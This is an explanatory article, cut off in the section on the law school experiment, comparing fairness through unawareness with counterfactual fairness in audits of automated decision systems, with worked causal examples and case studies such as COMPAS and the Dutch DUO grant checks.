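# Fairness through unawareness and counterfactual fairness in audits of AI decision systems

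## What do the two criteria require of a decision system?

Fairness through unawareness and counterfactual fairness are two criteria for judging whether an automated decision system discriminates by race, sex or another protected attribute, a characteristic its decisions are not supposed to depend on. Lenders, employers, insurers and universities use such systems to predict who will repay a loan or do well in a job, and courts use them to predict who will reoffend. A system satisfies fairness through unawareness if it does not use the protected attribute to make its decisions. It satisfies counterfactual fairness if each person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group and had everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced the counterfactual criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which also gave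 the definition of fairness through unawareness that later work quotes.

### Decision systems and what auditors can see

The notation is similar to that of Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Y is the outcome of interest, such as whether a borrower defaults, and Ŷ is the system's prediction of Y. A is the protected attribute, and X is all the other information about the person. An aware model takes the protected attribute as an input and computes Ŷ = f(X, A), while an unaware model computes Ŷ = f(X). Many systems work in two stages, first computing a score, as the American FICO system does for credit, and then accepting everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The protected attribute can enter at either stage. Which attributes deserve protection is a question for law and politics, and Kusner and colleagues take the answer as given.

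An audit checks whether a system follows particular claims, standards or expectations (*Data Patching*, 2026). External audits of software grew out of civil-rights studies of housing and employment. Some audits cover the organisation as much as the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes one such framework, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which covers procedures, records and activities.

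An auditor's access to a system limits what the auditor can find out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes access to the training data, the training procedure, the model architecture and the trained model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds source code, documentation and the developer's internal evaluations. Few auditors get all of it. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams may see everything, while outside researchers often have to treat the system as a black box, sending queries and recording the answers. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) further separates auditors who see only yes-or-no decisions from those who see the scores behind them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that outsiders can use query access alone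 to reverse-engineer a model or extract its training data. This risk gives firms a reason to limit access.

The most useful item for checking fairness through unawareness is the list of the model's inputs. Training data is a poor substitute because the same data can produce many different models, so a column headed "sex" in the training file does not show whether the finished model uses it.

### Fairness through unawareness

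Kusner and colleagues define an algorithm as fair through unawareness so long as protected attributes are "not explicitly used in the decision-making process". Any predictor of the form f(X), where X excludes the protected attributes, meets this definition.

The idea is older than the definition, and several of the people who first described it did so to reject it. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, called it naive to remove all the discriminatory attributes and expect discrimination to stop. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called the approach "fairness through blindness" and, in an appendix on harmful practices, wrote that a determined discriminator could defeat it. Hardt and colleagues (2016) used the phrase "fairness through unawareness" and also wrote that the approach does not work, because other features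 can reveal the protected attribute.

Kusner and colleagues credit fairness through unawareness to a more sympathetic source, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues. That paper does not use the name, but it gives a real argument for caring about inputs, which is that people have moral views about which facts a decision-maker may consider, regardless of how the decisions turn out. The researchers asked 100 American online workers about nine facts that a court might use to predict reoffending. Ninety-five per cent thought it fair to use the number of prior offences, but only 26 per cent thought it fair to use gender and 21 per cent race. When the question added that race would make the prediction more accurate, the share accepting its use rose to 42 per cent. These workers are not a representative sample of the public, but their answers suggest that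 many people object to the use of race as such, which a comparison of outcomes alone would miss.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists other names the criterion has since acquired, including blindness, anti-classification and treatment parity. The criterion is still used, for example in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, which makes it the first of two levels that a forecasting model should reach.

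Writers use the phrase "fairness through unawareness" for at least four different conditions, which is a bigger problem than the names. On the narrowest reading, the protected attribute is not an input when the system makes its decision. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) states that this applies to the threshold as well as the score. A lender whose score ignores race but who sets a separate cut-off for each race is using race. This matters in practice because Hardt and colleagues' remedy for a discriminatory score is to keep the score and choose thresholds separately for each group.

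Other definitions of unawareness cover training. *Machine learning fairness notions* describes unawareness as ignoring sensitive attributes while training the model, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) requires that they influence neither the training nor the decisions. A model can make decisions without the protected attribute and still fail these definitions because its developer used the attribute in training, typically to push the groups' acceptance rates closer together. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call methods that produce such models disparate learning processes. In the paper's invented hiring data, women had less work experience than men on average, and past employers had hired on experience alone. A model trained using applicants' sex, but run without it, came close to equal hiring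 rates by using hair length.

A further reading concerns only behaviour and requires that two people with the same X get the same output, whatever their A. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* treats this as equivalent to not using the attribute, which is very nearly right. Every unaware model behaves this way, but so does a model that takes A as an input and gives it a weight of zero. The difference matters to auditors because they can test a model's behaviour by querying it, without seeing the input list. Testing is harder with only a log of past decisions. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, consider a measure that compares each person's decision with those of the people most similar in X. If a man's nearest neighbours are all men, the measure can show perfect consistency even though the model uses sex.

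The most demanding reading requires removing proxies too, meaning inputs that carry information about the protected attribute, as a postcode may about race. Castelnovo and colleagues call this suppression. Somebody has to decide how strong a correlation is too strong, and suppression can discard a good deal of legitimate information. Awkwardly, the developer also needs data on the protected attribute to find the proxies.

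The table shows whether four lending systems meet the conditions on inputs, training and behaviour. All four keep postcode as an input, so none satisfies the version of fairness through unawareness that requires removing proxies.

| System | A is not an input at decision time | Training did not use A | Output does not respond to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained and run without A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
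| Model trained with A to even out acceptance rates, then run without it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model that takes A as an input and gives it zero weight | No | No | Yes |
| Score trained without A, with a separate cut-off for each group | No | Yes | No |

From here on, fairness through unawareness means that the system does not use the protected attribute as an input, either when it computes the score or when it applies the cut-off. This is the closest reading of Kusner and colleagues' wording, and an auditor can check it directly. If a system acts in many steps and looks up information along the way, the condition has to hold at every step. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (Belle, 2023) formalises the condition for such agents as a limit on knowledge, under which the agent must never learn an applicant's sex while carrying out its plan.

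### Causal models

Unlike fairness through unawareness, counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, because it refers to a world that nobody observes. Kusner and colleagues use the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a causal model consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables, and an equation for each observed variable that gives its value in terms of its causes.

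Take an entrance test. Let A = 1 for applicants from a group that gets worse schooling and A = 0 for everyone else. Let U be an applicant's talent, which no one measures directly, and suppose that worse schooling costs ten points. The test score is then

S = U − 10A.

This is a structural equation, which means that the right-hand side produces the left, unlike in ordinary algebra. So if a clerk mistypes a score, the applicant's talent and group stay the same. The causal graph shows the same causes and effects without the numbers, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, here A → S ← U. The arrows may not form a loop.

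The descendants of A are the variables that one can reach from A by following one or more arrows forward. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, whether people default on a loan depends on whether they have a job. They get the job if they are qualified and either the employer is unprejudiced or they do not belong to the group the employer dislikes. Employment is then a descendant of group membership, and so is default, through employment, even though no lender has acted. Qualifications and the employer's prejudice are background variables in this model.

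By definition, no observed variable causes a background variable, so the analyst is assuming that A does not influence it. Someone who thought that worse schooling reduced talent as well as test scores would have to draw a different graph for the entrance test and would get different answers.

Finally, intervening on a variable means replacing the equation that normally determines it with a fixed value, roughly as an experimenter does when assigning treatments at random. All the other equations stay the same, and the change passes through them to the variable's descendants.

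### Counterfactual fairness

Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person gets when an intervention sets their protected attribute to a, and Ŷ(a′) for the prediction when it sets the attribute to some other value a′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of inputs x and group a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A can take.

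For a person with characteristics x who belongs to group a, the left side is the probability that this person receives prediction y as things are. The right side is the probability that the same person would have received y as a member of group a′. The part after the vertical bar is identical on both sides and includes the person's real group. It records what is known about the person in the actual world, which provides evidence about their background variables. Those variables stay the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

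Pearl's procedure for computing such a quantity has three steps. For example, suppose an applicant with A = 1 and a test score of 60 applies to a university that admits anyone who scores at least 65.

1. Abduction: infer the background variables from what is known about the person. Since 60 = U − 10, this applicant has U = 70.
2. Action: intervene on the protected attribute. Set A to 0 and leave U at 70.
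3. Prediction: run the equations forward again. The score becomes 70 − 0 = 70.

The university rejects this applicant with a score of 60, but would have admitted the same applicant with a score of 70 had they been in the other group, so the admission rule is not counterfactually fair. A person's counterfactual gap is the difference between their actual prediction and the one they would have had in the other group. For this applicant, the gap is ten points.

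In this example, abduction gives a single value for U, but often it cannot, so the definition compares probabilities. Suppose that bad schooling lowers some people's scores by 20 points and doesn't affect others', and that no one can tell which applicants were affected. An applicant with A = 1 and a score of 60 then has a talent of either 80 or 60. If the two are equally likely, the applicant would have had an equal chance of scoring 80 or 60 in the other group. The actual chance of admission is zero and the counterfactual chance is one half, so the rule again fails counterfactual fairness, though no one can say whether this applicant lost a place.

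The prediction step distinguishes a counterfactual from a change of label. Changing the applicant's recorded group from 1 to 0 but leaving the score at 60 would produce another rejection and no sign of a problem. Castelnovo and colleagues illustrate this with the 1973 Berkeley admissions figures, where women tended to apply to the more demanding departments. On the usual causal reading, a male applicant would have applied to a more demanding department had he been a woman, so his file would differ in department as well as sex.

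Counterfactual fairness is also a fairly strict condition on individuals. Kusner and colleagues contrast it with the weaker demand that the protected attribute have no effect on the average acceptance rate. A system could meet that demand while treating half the people much worse because of their group and the other half much better. Counterfactual fairness compares how a person is treated with how the same person would have been treated in the other group, not with how the system treats other people who look alike on paper. Two applicants who both score 60, one from each group, have talents of 70 and 60. A system that ranked them by talent would treat them differently and still be counterfactually fair, since neither applicant's talent would change with their group.

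In an earlier textbook, Pearl and two co-authors proposed a similar measure, the probability that a decision would have been different if the person had belonged to the other group, given the person's characteristics and the decision they received. Kusner and colleagues consider this measure suitable for explaining decisions already made by an existing process. Their own definition does not condition on the decision, because someone designing a new predictor has no decision yet.

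The definition is easier to apply with Kusner and colleagues' first lemma, which states that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. Setting A to a different value changes nothing that determines these variables, so they have the same distribution in the actual and the counterfactual world. Any function of them therefore does too, as the definition requires.

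In the entrance test, talent (U) is not a descendant of A, so a rule that admits everyone with U of at least 65 is counterfactually fair. It admits the applicant above in either world. The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A predictor that uses descendants of A can still be counterfactually fair if their dependence on A cancels out, as it does in S + 10A, which equals U.

The lemma also allows a system to use the mother's race freely if only the child's race is on the protected list, because the mother's race is a cause of the child's race and not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues blame the list, and say that anyone who protects an attribute should also protect its causes. Neither criterion requires accuracy, so a university that rejected every applicant would satisfy both.

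A third criterion, demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1).

Fairness through unawareness bars a model from using the protected attribute as an input, while counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to the other group. The rule that admits everyone scoring at least 65 uses only the test score, so an auditor can confirm that it is unaware from the list of inputs. The auditor also needs the equation S = U − 10A to discover that the rule rejected someone it would have admitted from the other group, and neither the list of inputs nor the record of decisions contains that equation.

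## What happens when protected attributes are removed from a model?

To make a model unaware, a developer deletes the protected attribute from the inputs and retrains the model. The new model cannot use the attribute directly, but retraining also resets the weight of every other input, so the difference in outcomes between groups may shrink, stay the same or grow. Critics have found five ways in which removal can fail, some of which have caused documented harm. However, more recent experiments suggest that the case for removal is stronger than early critics thought.

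### Other inputs encode the attribute

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans to predict who will have trouble repaying. The data do not include skin colour, so the model relies on postcode, a possible proxy for it. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call this redundant encoding, because other data contain the information that the developer left out.

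The remaining inputs can together predict a protected attribute even if none of them predicts it well alone. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how well they do so in seven datasets common in fairness research, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a classifier that guesses people's sex, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC for race in records of criminal defendants was only 0.69. For sex, it was 0.93 in Adult, a set of US census records, and 0.998 in a collection of chest X-rays, so deleting sex from these two datasets does very little to hide it.

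A Dutch case shows that redundant encoding does not require machine learning. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education, known as DUO, checked whether students with grants for living away from home actually lived away from home. It chose whom to investigate partly with a simple rule that gave higher scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents. The rule did not use migration background. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters using only type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. In the cluster that fared worst, the rule classed 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the cluster that fared best, the figures were 3% and 10%.

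The inputs also revealed more about students' backgrounds in combination than separately. Young students were less likely than average to have a non-European background, but those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents were much more likely to. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan. The difference in high-risk rates does not by itself show that the rule was inaccurate at identifying students who misused grants, because DUO had established the facts for only 3,179 students.

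### A correlated input takes over the attribute's weight

Removal can also change what the other inputs do. Suppose that, in a lender's data, the risk of default in percentage points is 2W + 10A, where W = 1 for people who live in a certain district and A = 1 for members of the protected group. The group makes up 70% of the district's residents and 20% of people elsewhere. A model with both inputs adds 2 points for living in the district. A model with W alone adds

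2 + 10 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 7 points,

because the district now also stands in for the group. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In general, the weight on W rises by the weight that A would have had, multiplied by the difference that W makes to the chance of belonging to the group.

The new model extends the group's penalty to its neighbours in the district. A district resident from outside the group now gets a predicted risk of 9 points instead of 2, and a group member who lives elsewhere gets 2 instead of 10. A developer can prevent this by training the model with both inputs and then scoring everybody as if A had the same value, which keeps the district's weight at 2. An applicant's group then has no direct effect on their score, although the model was trained on group data.

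Auditors can use the same arithmetic to test for proxies. They regress the system's output on a suspected proxy and some legitimate factors, then repeat the regression with the protected attribute added. If the proxy's coefficient changes, the proxy was standing in for the attribute. Pope and Sydnor used this test on employment data in 2011. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found that the usual formula for the test's statistical significance wrongly treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. This typically overstates the uncertainty and hides real changes in the coefficient.

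Huang and Hooker applied a corrected formula to quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had collected from 34 car insurers in Illinois. All the quotes were for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, and only the company and zip code varied. The researchers flagged an insurer if the shift was statistically significant and exceeded 10% of the original coefficient. Using the usual formula, they flagged none of the 34. Using the corrected one, they found a significant shift for all 34 and flagged the 16 where it also exceeded 10%. Every insurer charged between $34 and $158 a year more in mostly non-white zip codes than in white ones with similar risk.

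These figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of wrongdoing by any company. They compare zip codes rather than individual customers, and the insurance industry disputes their measure of risk, which averages losses across all insurers. The test also shows the pattern of prices but not how an insurer's model produced it.

### Biased labels stay biased

A model learns to predict the outcome its developer recorded. If the records are biased against a group, deleting an input does not correct them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of arrests. Among people who commit the same offence, American police arrest black and white people at different rates, particularly for minor offences such as drug use. A model trained to predict arrests can therefore overstate the risk that black defendants will reoffend,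 whether or not race is among its inputs. This is hard to fix because usually only arrests and convictions are observed. Many developers instead predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this error.

The harm depends on how well the other inputs encode the group. In the training data, Ceccon and colleagues changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable recorded outcomes, such as good credit or a diagnosis that leads to care, to unfavourable ones. They then trained models without the protected attribute and tested them on people whose recorded outcomes they had not changed. The table gives the gap between the groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model correctly identifies.

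| Data and protected attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
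| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

If the other inputs identify the group almost perfectly, a model can reproduce the bias against that group without changing its predictions for everyone else. If they identify the group poorly, the model cannot limit the bias to that group, so it predicts worse outcomes for both groups and the gap between them hardly widens. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies from the Adult dataset one by one, the same amount of label bias widened the gap less and less. The experiment treats the original labels as correct, so it measures only the bias that the researchers added.

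### The same score can mean different risks

An unaware model can also be wrong about a group because the attribute it leaves out helps predict the outcome. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, and whose scores ignore sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended. Among defendants who scored seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Across the whole range of scores, women were about as likely to reoffend as men who scored two points lower.

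Women in many places reoffend less often than men of the same age with similar criminal histories and substance use. A score that leaves out sex gives the same number to men and women with the same record. Since most defendants are men, that number is closer to the men's risk than to the women's.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a judge should detain a defendant if the probability of a crime exceeds the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the threshold is 50%, and the judge should detain men who score seven but release women with the same score. A judge who relies on the score alone must treat both groups the same way, and will detain some women who are less dangerous than men who go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this discrimination against women, and say that a rule using sex could detain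 fewer people and keep the public just as safe. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and the state's Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016, reasoning that accuracy benefits defendants too.

The argument is convincing only if the records of reoffending are equally reliable for both sexes. If police are less likely to arrest women for the same conduct, part of women's apparently lower reoffending rate is an error in the labels. The problem is more serious with race. Where police arrest one group more readily, a model that uses race as an input will raise that group's scores and appear more accurate for doing so, because the arrest records used to check it contain the same bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore recommend separate models for separate groups only if the labels are accurate. An auditor has to judge whether they are before deciding whether a score that ignores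 the protected attribute is a protection or a mistake.

### Disparities become harder to measure

An organisation with an unaware model may still keep the protected attribute on file. But many organisations never collect it, often because of privacy law, so they cannot compare how their system treats different groups.

DUO used its rule to score more than 350,000 students, and the rule's effect on those with a non-European background went unnoticed for over ten years. When people raised concerns, DUO had to ask the national statistics office for figures on students' countries of birth and origin. The office supplied only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and published nothing about groups of fewer than ten. As a result, Holstege and colleagues could only estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

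Their clustering method needs no demographic data. It starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits whichever cluster has the most variation in high-risk classifications. This can lead an auditor to a group that the system treats harshly, but someone still has to find out who is in the group and whether the treatment is justified. American lenders rarely know their applicants' race and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma (2026) warns in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that such estimates can bias the measured disparities as well as make them less certain.

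### Finding proxies, and removing them too

Because redundant encoding defeats simple removal, developers often look for proxies to remove as well. According to Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, firms tend to combine human judgment with rough statistical checks and to sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. The usual checks measure how strongly an input relates to the protected attribute across the whole population, so they can miss an input that reveals group membership for only a few people. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people in one narrow band of an input's values. The correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.02, and the AUROC was 0.52.

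Sharma proposes looking for the most revealing value instead of the average. The test calculates the group's share among people with each value, or range of values, of an input, and flags the input if the largest share reaches the threshold

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more common the value must be among members than among non-members. With π = 0.2 and B = 19, the threshold is about 0.83. The formula sets the same standard of evidence for large and small groups. A fixed cut-off of 95% would instead require B = 19 for a group that made up half the population and B = 614 for one that made up 3%, so it would miss most proxies for small minorities.

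On the Adult data, the test flagged "Husband" as a proxy for being male and "Wife" as a proxy for being female, which helps to explain why the other inputs predict sex so well. It also flagged birth in China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, ranked birth in the United States above birth in any of those three countries. But the test examines one input at a time, so it could pass inputs that, like DUO's, reveal more in combination. The organisation that runs the test also chooses B.

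The classifier that Ceccon and colleagues used detects combinations of inputs, but it gives only an average over everyone. Even methods that look at all the inputs together can disagree. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) examines techniques that developers use to condense data before making predictions. The researchers withheld people's age or income and checked whether it reappeared in the condensed version. With a self-organising map, which places similar records near one another on a grid, one coordinate had a correlation of up to 0.85 with the withheld attribute. With five more common techniques, the correlation never exceeded 0.44 on the same data. An auditor who tried only those five would have underestimated how much information about the attribute remained.

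Finding that a model encodes an attribute does not show that the model is unfair. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that many diseases are more common in one sex or produce different symptoms, so a model that uses only medical evidence will still encode sex. Their ordinary chest X-ray models never received the patient's sex, but a second classifier could recover it from the models' internal representations with an AUROC of 0.98.

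The researchers then tried to remove the demographic information by training models whose internal representations had nearly the same distribution in every group. They tested this on seven tasks in which they had made the outcome rarer in one group. On a Dutch dataset, it cut the gap in selection rates between groups from 0.30 to 0.01. But among people with the same true outcome, the gap in error rates between groups rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUROC for the task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The error gap grew in four of the seven tasks and shrank in the other three, which included both X-ray tasks.

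A model that flags the same share of two groups must make mistakes if the outcome is more common in one of them. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have a disease, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between 30 and 10. Parikh and colleagues had better results when they matched the groups only among people with the same outcome. On the Dutch data, this gave an error gap of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.89. But the method relies on the recorded outcomes, so biased labels would undermine it.

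A milder option is to alter a proxy instead of deleting it. In Californian census data, Sharma found that having no high-school diploma was a proxy for the census category "some other race". Deleting education from a model that predicts income lowered its AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887. An adjusted version of the education variable revealed much less about race, and with most settings it kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. The adjustment only limits what education reveals on its own, so the remaining inputs together can still encode race.

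### The case for removal

Removing the protected attribute does not itself cause most of these problems. Models that use the attribute also have other inputs that encode it, and they learn from the same biased labels. An organisation can keep the attribute on file for audits without giving it to the model. Removal does shift weight to correlated inputs and lead to misjudged risks, and both effects have to be compared with what a model that uses the attribute would have done.

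Removing a protected attribute can narrow the gap between groups even when the model shifts weight to a proxy. In the lending example, suppose half the population lives in the district. The two groups' average predicted risk differs by 11 points when the model uses A and by about 3.5 when it does not, because the district is only a rough substitute for group membership.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, tested how often this happens with real data. They used US census records, with up to 3.2 million people per task, to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 and whether they had a job, and records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers to predict who would find work. For each task, they trained aware and unaware versions of two common kinds of model: logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight,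 and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The protected attributes were sex and race in the American data, and gender and citizenship in the Swiss data.

Removing the attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes raised it slightly. The gap in selection rates (the share of each group that the model classed as positive) fell by 15% to 80%. The largest reductions came from removing sex. Removing race from the census models reduced the gap by around 20%.

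The reason for such a large effect at so small a cost is clearest in logistic regression. The model adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and turns it into a probability with the function

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If group membership is an input, it changes z by the same amount for every member, but the effect on the probability p depends on the person's starting probability. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when p is 0.95. If two people differ only in their group and have predicted probabilities of 95% and 90%, their values of z are 2.94 and 2.20, a difference of about 0.75. For someone at 50%, a rise of 0.75 in z increases the probability to 68%. The same weight therefore changes the probability by five points near the top of the scale and by 18 points at a 50% threshold, where it can change the decision.

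Accuracy hardly falls because people near the threshold are about equally likely to have either outcome. If someone has a 52% chance of earning $50,000, changing the prediction from yes to no raises the chance of error only from 48% to 52%. Reversing many such predictions can change a group's selection rate substantially while barely changing the number of errors. This is an example of model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate but select different people.

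In a simple illustration, Höltgen and Oliver used New York census data to predict income from education alone or from education and sex. Under the aware model, which used sex, women needed a master's degree to be classed as high earners, while men needed only an associate's degree, which usually takes two years. This model classed 48% of men and 21% of women as high earners. The unaware model, which used only education, classed 39% of men and 45% of women as high earners, because more of the women had advanced degrees. Its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 70.0% for the aware model.

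Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work, and planned to offer costly training only to the middle group. A published version of the model lowered women's scores, and lowered them further if they had care duties, which it did not count for men. It placed 5% of women and 3% of men in the group with the worst prospects. Defenders of the system said it reflected people's real chances on the labour market. The service has not put the algorithm into use.

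Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they rebuilt the system with the Swiss records. They put people in the bottom group if the model gave them less than a 25% chance of being employed for at least six of the next 24 months.

| Model | Men in the bottom group | Women in the bottom group | Gap in percentage points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
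| Boosted trees, unaware | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |
| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, unaware | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |

The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who found enough work above one who did not. With boosted trees, it fell by only 0.003, while the gap between women and men shrank by nearly two-thirds. Two models can thus predict people's chances about equally well and still exclude quite different numbers of women, so the appeal to real chances made by defenders of the Austrian system does not justify choosing the model that excludes more.

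The result also fits the evidence on COMPAS. Removing an attribute eliminates whatever effect it had in the model that included it. Including sex lowers women's predicted risk of reoffending, so leaving it out of a court's model puts women at a disadvantage. In the employment models, including sex lowered women's predicted chances of work, so removing it helped them.

Höltgen and Oliver do not claim that unawareness is enough to make a system fair, and they suggest that developers try models both with and without protected attributes. They did not compare removal with methods designed to reduce disparities, such as adjusting thresholds. The American tasks are benchmarks, not decisions that any agency makes. The Swiss reconstruction does not show whether training would have helped the people it excluded. Some of the narrowing also came from placing more men in the bottom group.

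Selection rates are also poor evidence of counterfactual fairness. Suppose that in the entrance test, where the score is S = U − 10A, applicants with A = 1 were on average ten points more talented than the others, with the same spread. Both groups would then have the same score distribution, and the rule that admits everyone scoring at least 65 would accept equal shares of each. Yet every applicant with A = 1 would have scored ten points higher if they had been in the other group.

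## How is a counterfactually fair model built, and what does it cost?

To make a model counterfactually fair, a developer has to keep its predictions from reflecting the protected attribute's effects on the other inputs. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumptions for doing this. Stronger assumptions let the model use more of the information in people's files.

### Three levels of assumption

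Level 1 uses only observed inputs that are not descendants of the protected attribute A. The developer has to know which variables A influences, but doesn't need equations or background variables. Inputs that qualify are hard to find because race and sex can influence schooling, jobs, income and address. A lender working at level 1 might have little left to use but the applicant's age.

Level 2 adds a background variable U, such as talent, that partly determines the observed inputs. Two people with the same talent and the same group can still get different test scores by luck. The developer cannot observe anyone's talent, but can calculate the probability of each value given the person's inputs and group, P(U | x, a), and predict from that.

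Modellers are supposed to choose background variables using knowledge of the subject, but that knowledge can be limited, as an example in an appendix to the 2017 paper shows. Kusner and colleagues used New York police records of 38,609 stops of men in 2014 to explain arrests, searches, frisks and the use of force by race and a single background variable, which they labelled "criminality". They do not claim that this model has a solid theoretical basis. The variable stands for anything unrelated to race that affected how officers behaved, so a man's age or clothes could also raise his "criminality".

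At level 3, the developer assumes that each observed variable is a function of its causes plus an error term. The developer regresses each input on the protected attribute and keeps the residual, the difference between a person's actual value and the value the regression predicts for their group. In the entrance test, where S = U − 10A, suppose average talent is 60 in both groups. The average score is then 60 for applicants with A = 0 and 50 for those with A = 1. An applicant with A = 1 who scores 60 has a residual of +10, and an applicant with A = 0 and the same score has a residual of 0. The model then predicts from the residuals. It keeps more information than a level 2 model because the developer knows each residual exactly, but the developer has to assume that belonging to the A = 1 group lowers every member's score by the same number of points.

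### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues call their training procedure FairLearning. It takes a dataset and a causal model and works as follows.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from P(U | x, a). If there is no formula for this distribution, sample from it by simulation.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, each containing one of the drawn values.
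3. Train an ordinary predictor, such as a logistic regression or a neural network, to predict the recorded outcome from U and from any inputs that are not descendants of A.
4. For a new person, infer the distribution of U from their inputs and group, calculate the prediction for each value of U, and report the average.

The predictor trained in step 3 never receives A, but steps 1 and 4 require it. A score of 60 on the entrance test means a talent of 70 in one group and 60 in the other, so nobody can infer an applicant's talent from the score without knowing their group. Models built at levels 2 and 3 therefore fail fairness through unawareness by design, whether or not the law permits this use of A. Only level 1 satisfies both criteria. Ricardo Silva, who wrote the 2017 paper with three others, recalls in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024)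 that they worded the definition to make explicit that unawareness was "a silly concept" and that taking A into account was important.

The averaging in step 4 can undo some of the fairness. A prediction calculated from U itself is counterfactually fair, but the model has to estimate U from a person's data, which might have been different if they had belonged to another group. The earlier applicant with a score of 60, for example, is equally likely to have a talent of 80 or 60, because bad schooling lowers some people's scores by 20 points and doesn't affect others'. The model averages these to 70, so a university with a cut-off of 65 admits them. In the other group, their score would have revealed their talent exactly, and they would have been admitted only if it was 80, which is an even chance.

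### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, score on the LSAT entrance exam, grade-point average (GPA) before law school and average grade in the first year. They set out to predict first-year grades without bias by race or sex. They believed that both influenced all three marks, so no input qualified for level 1.

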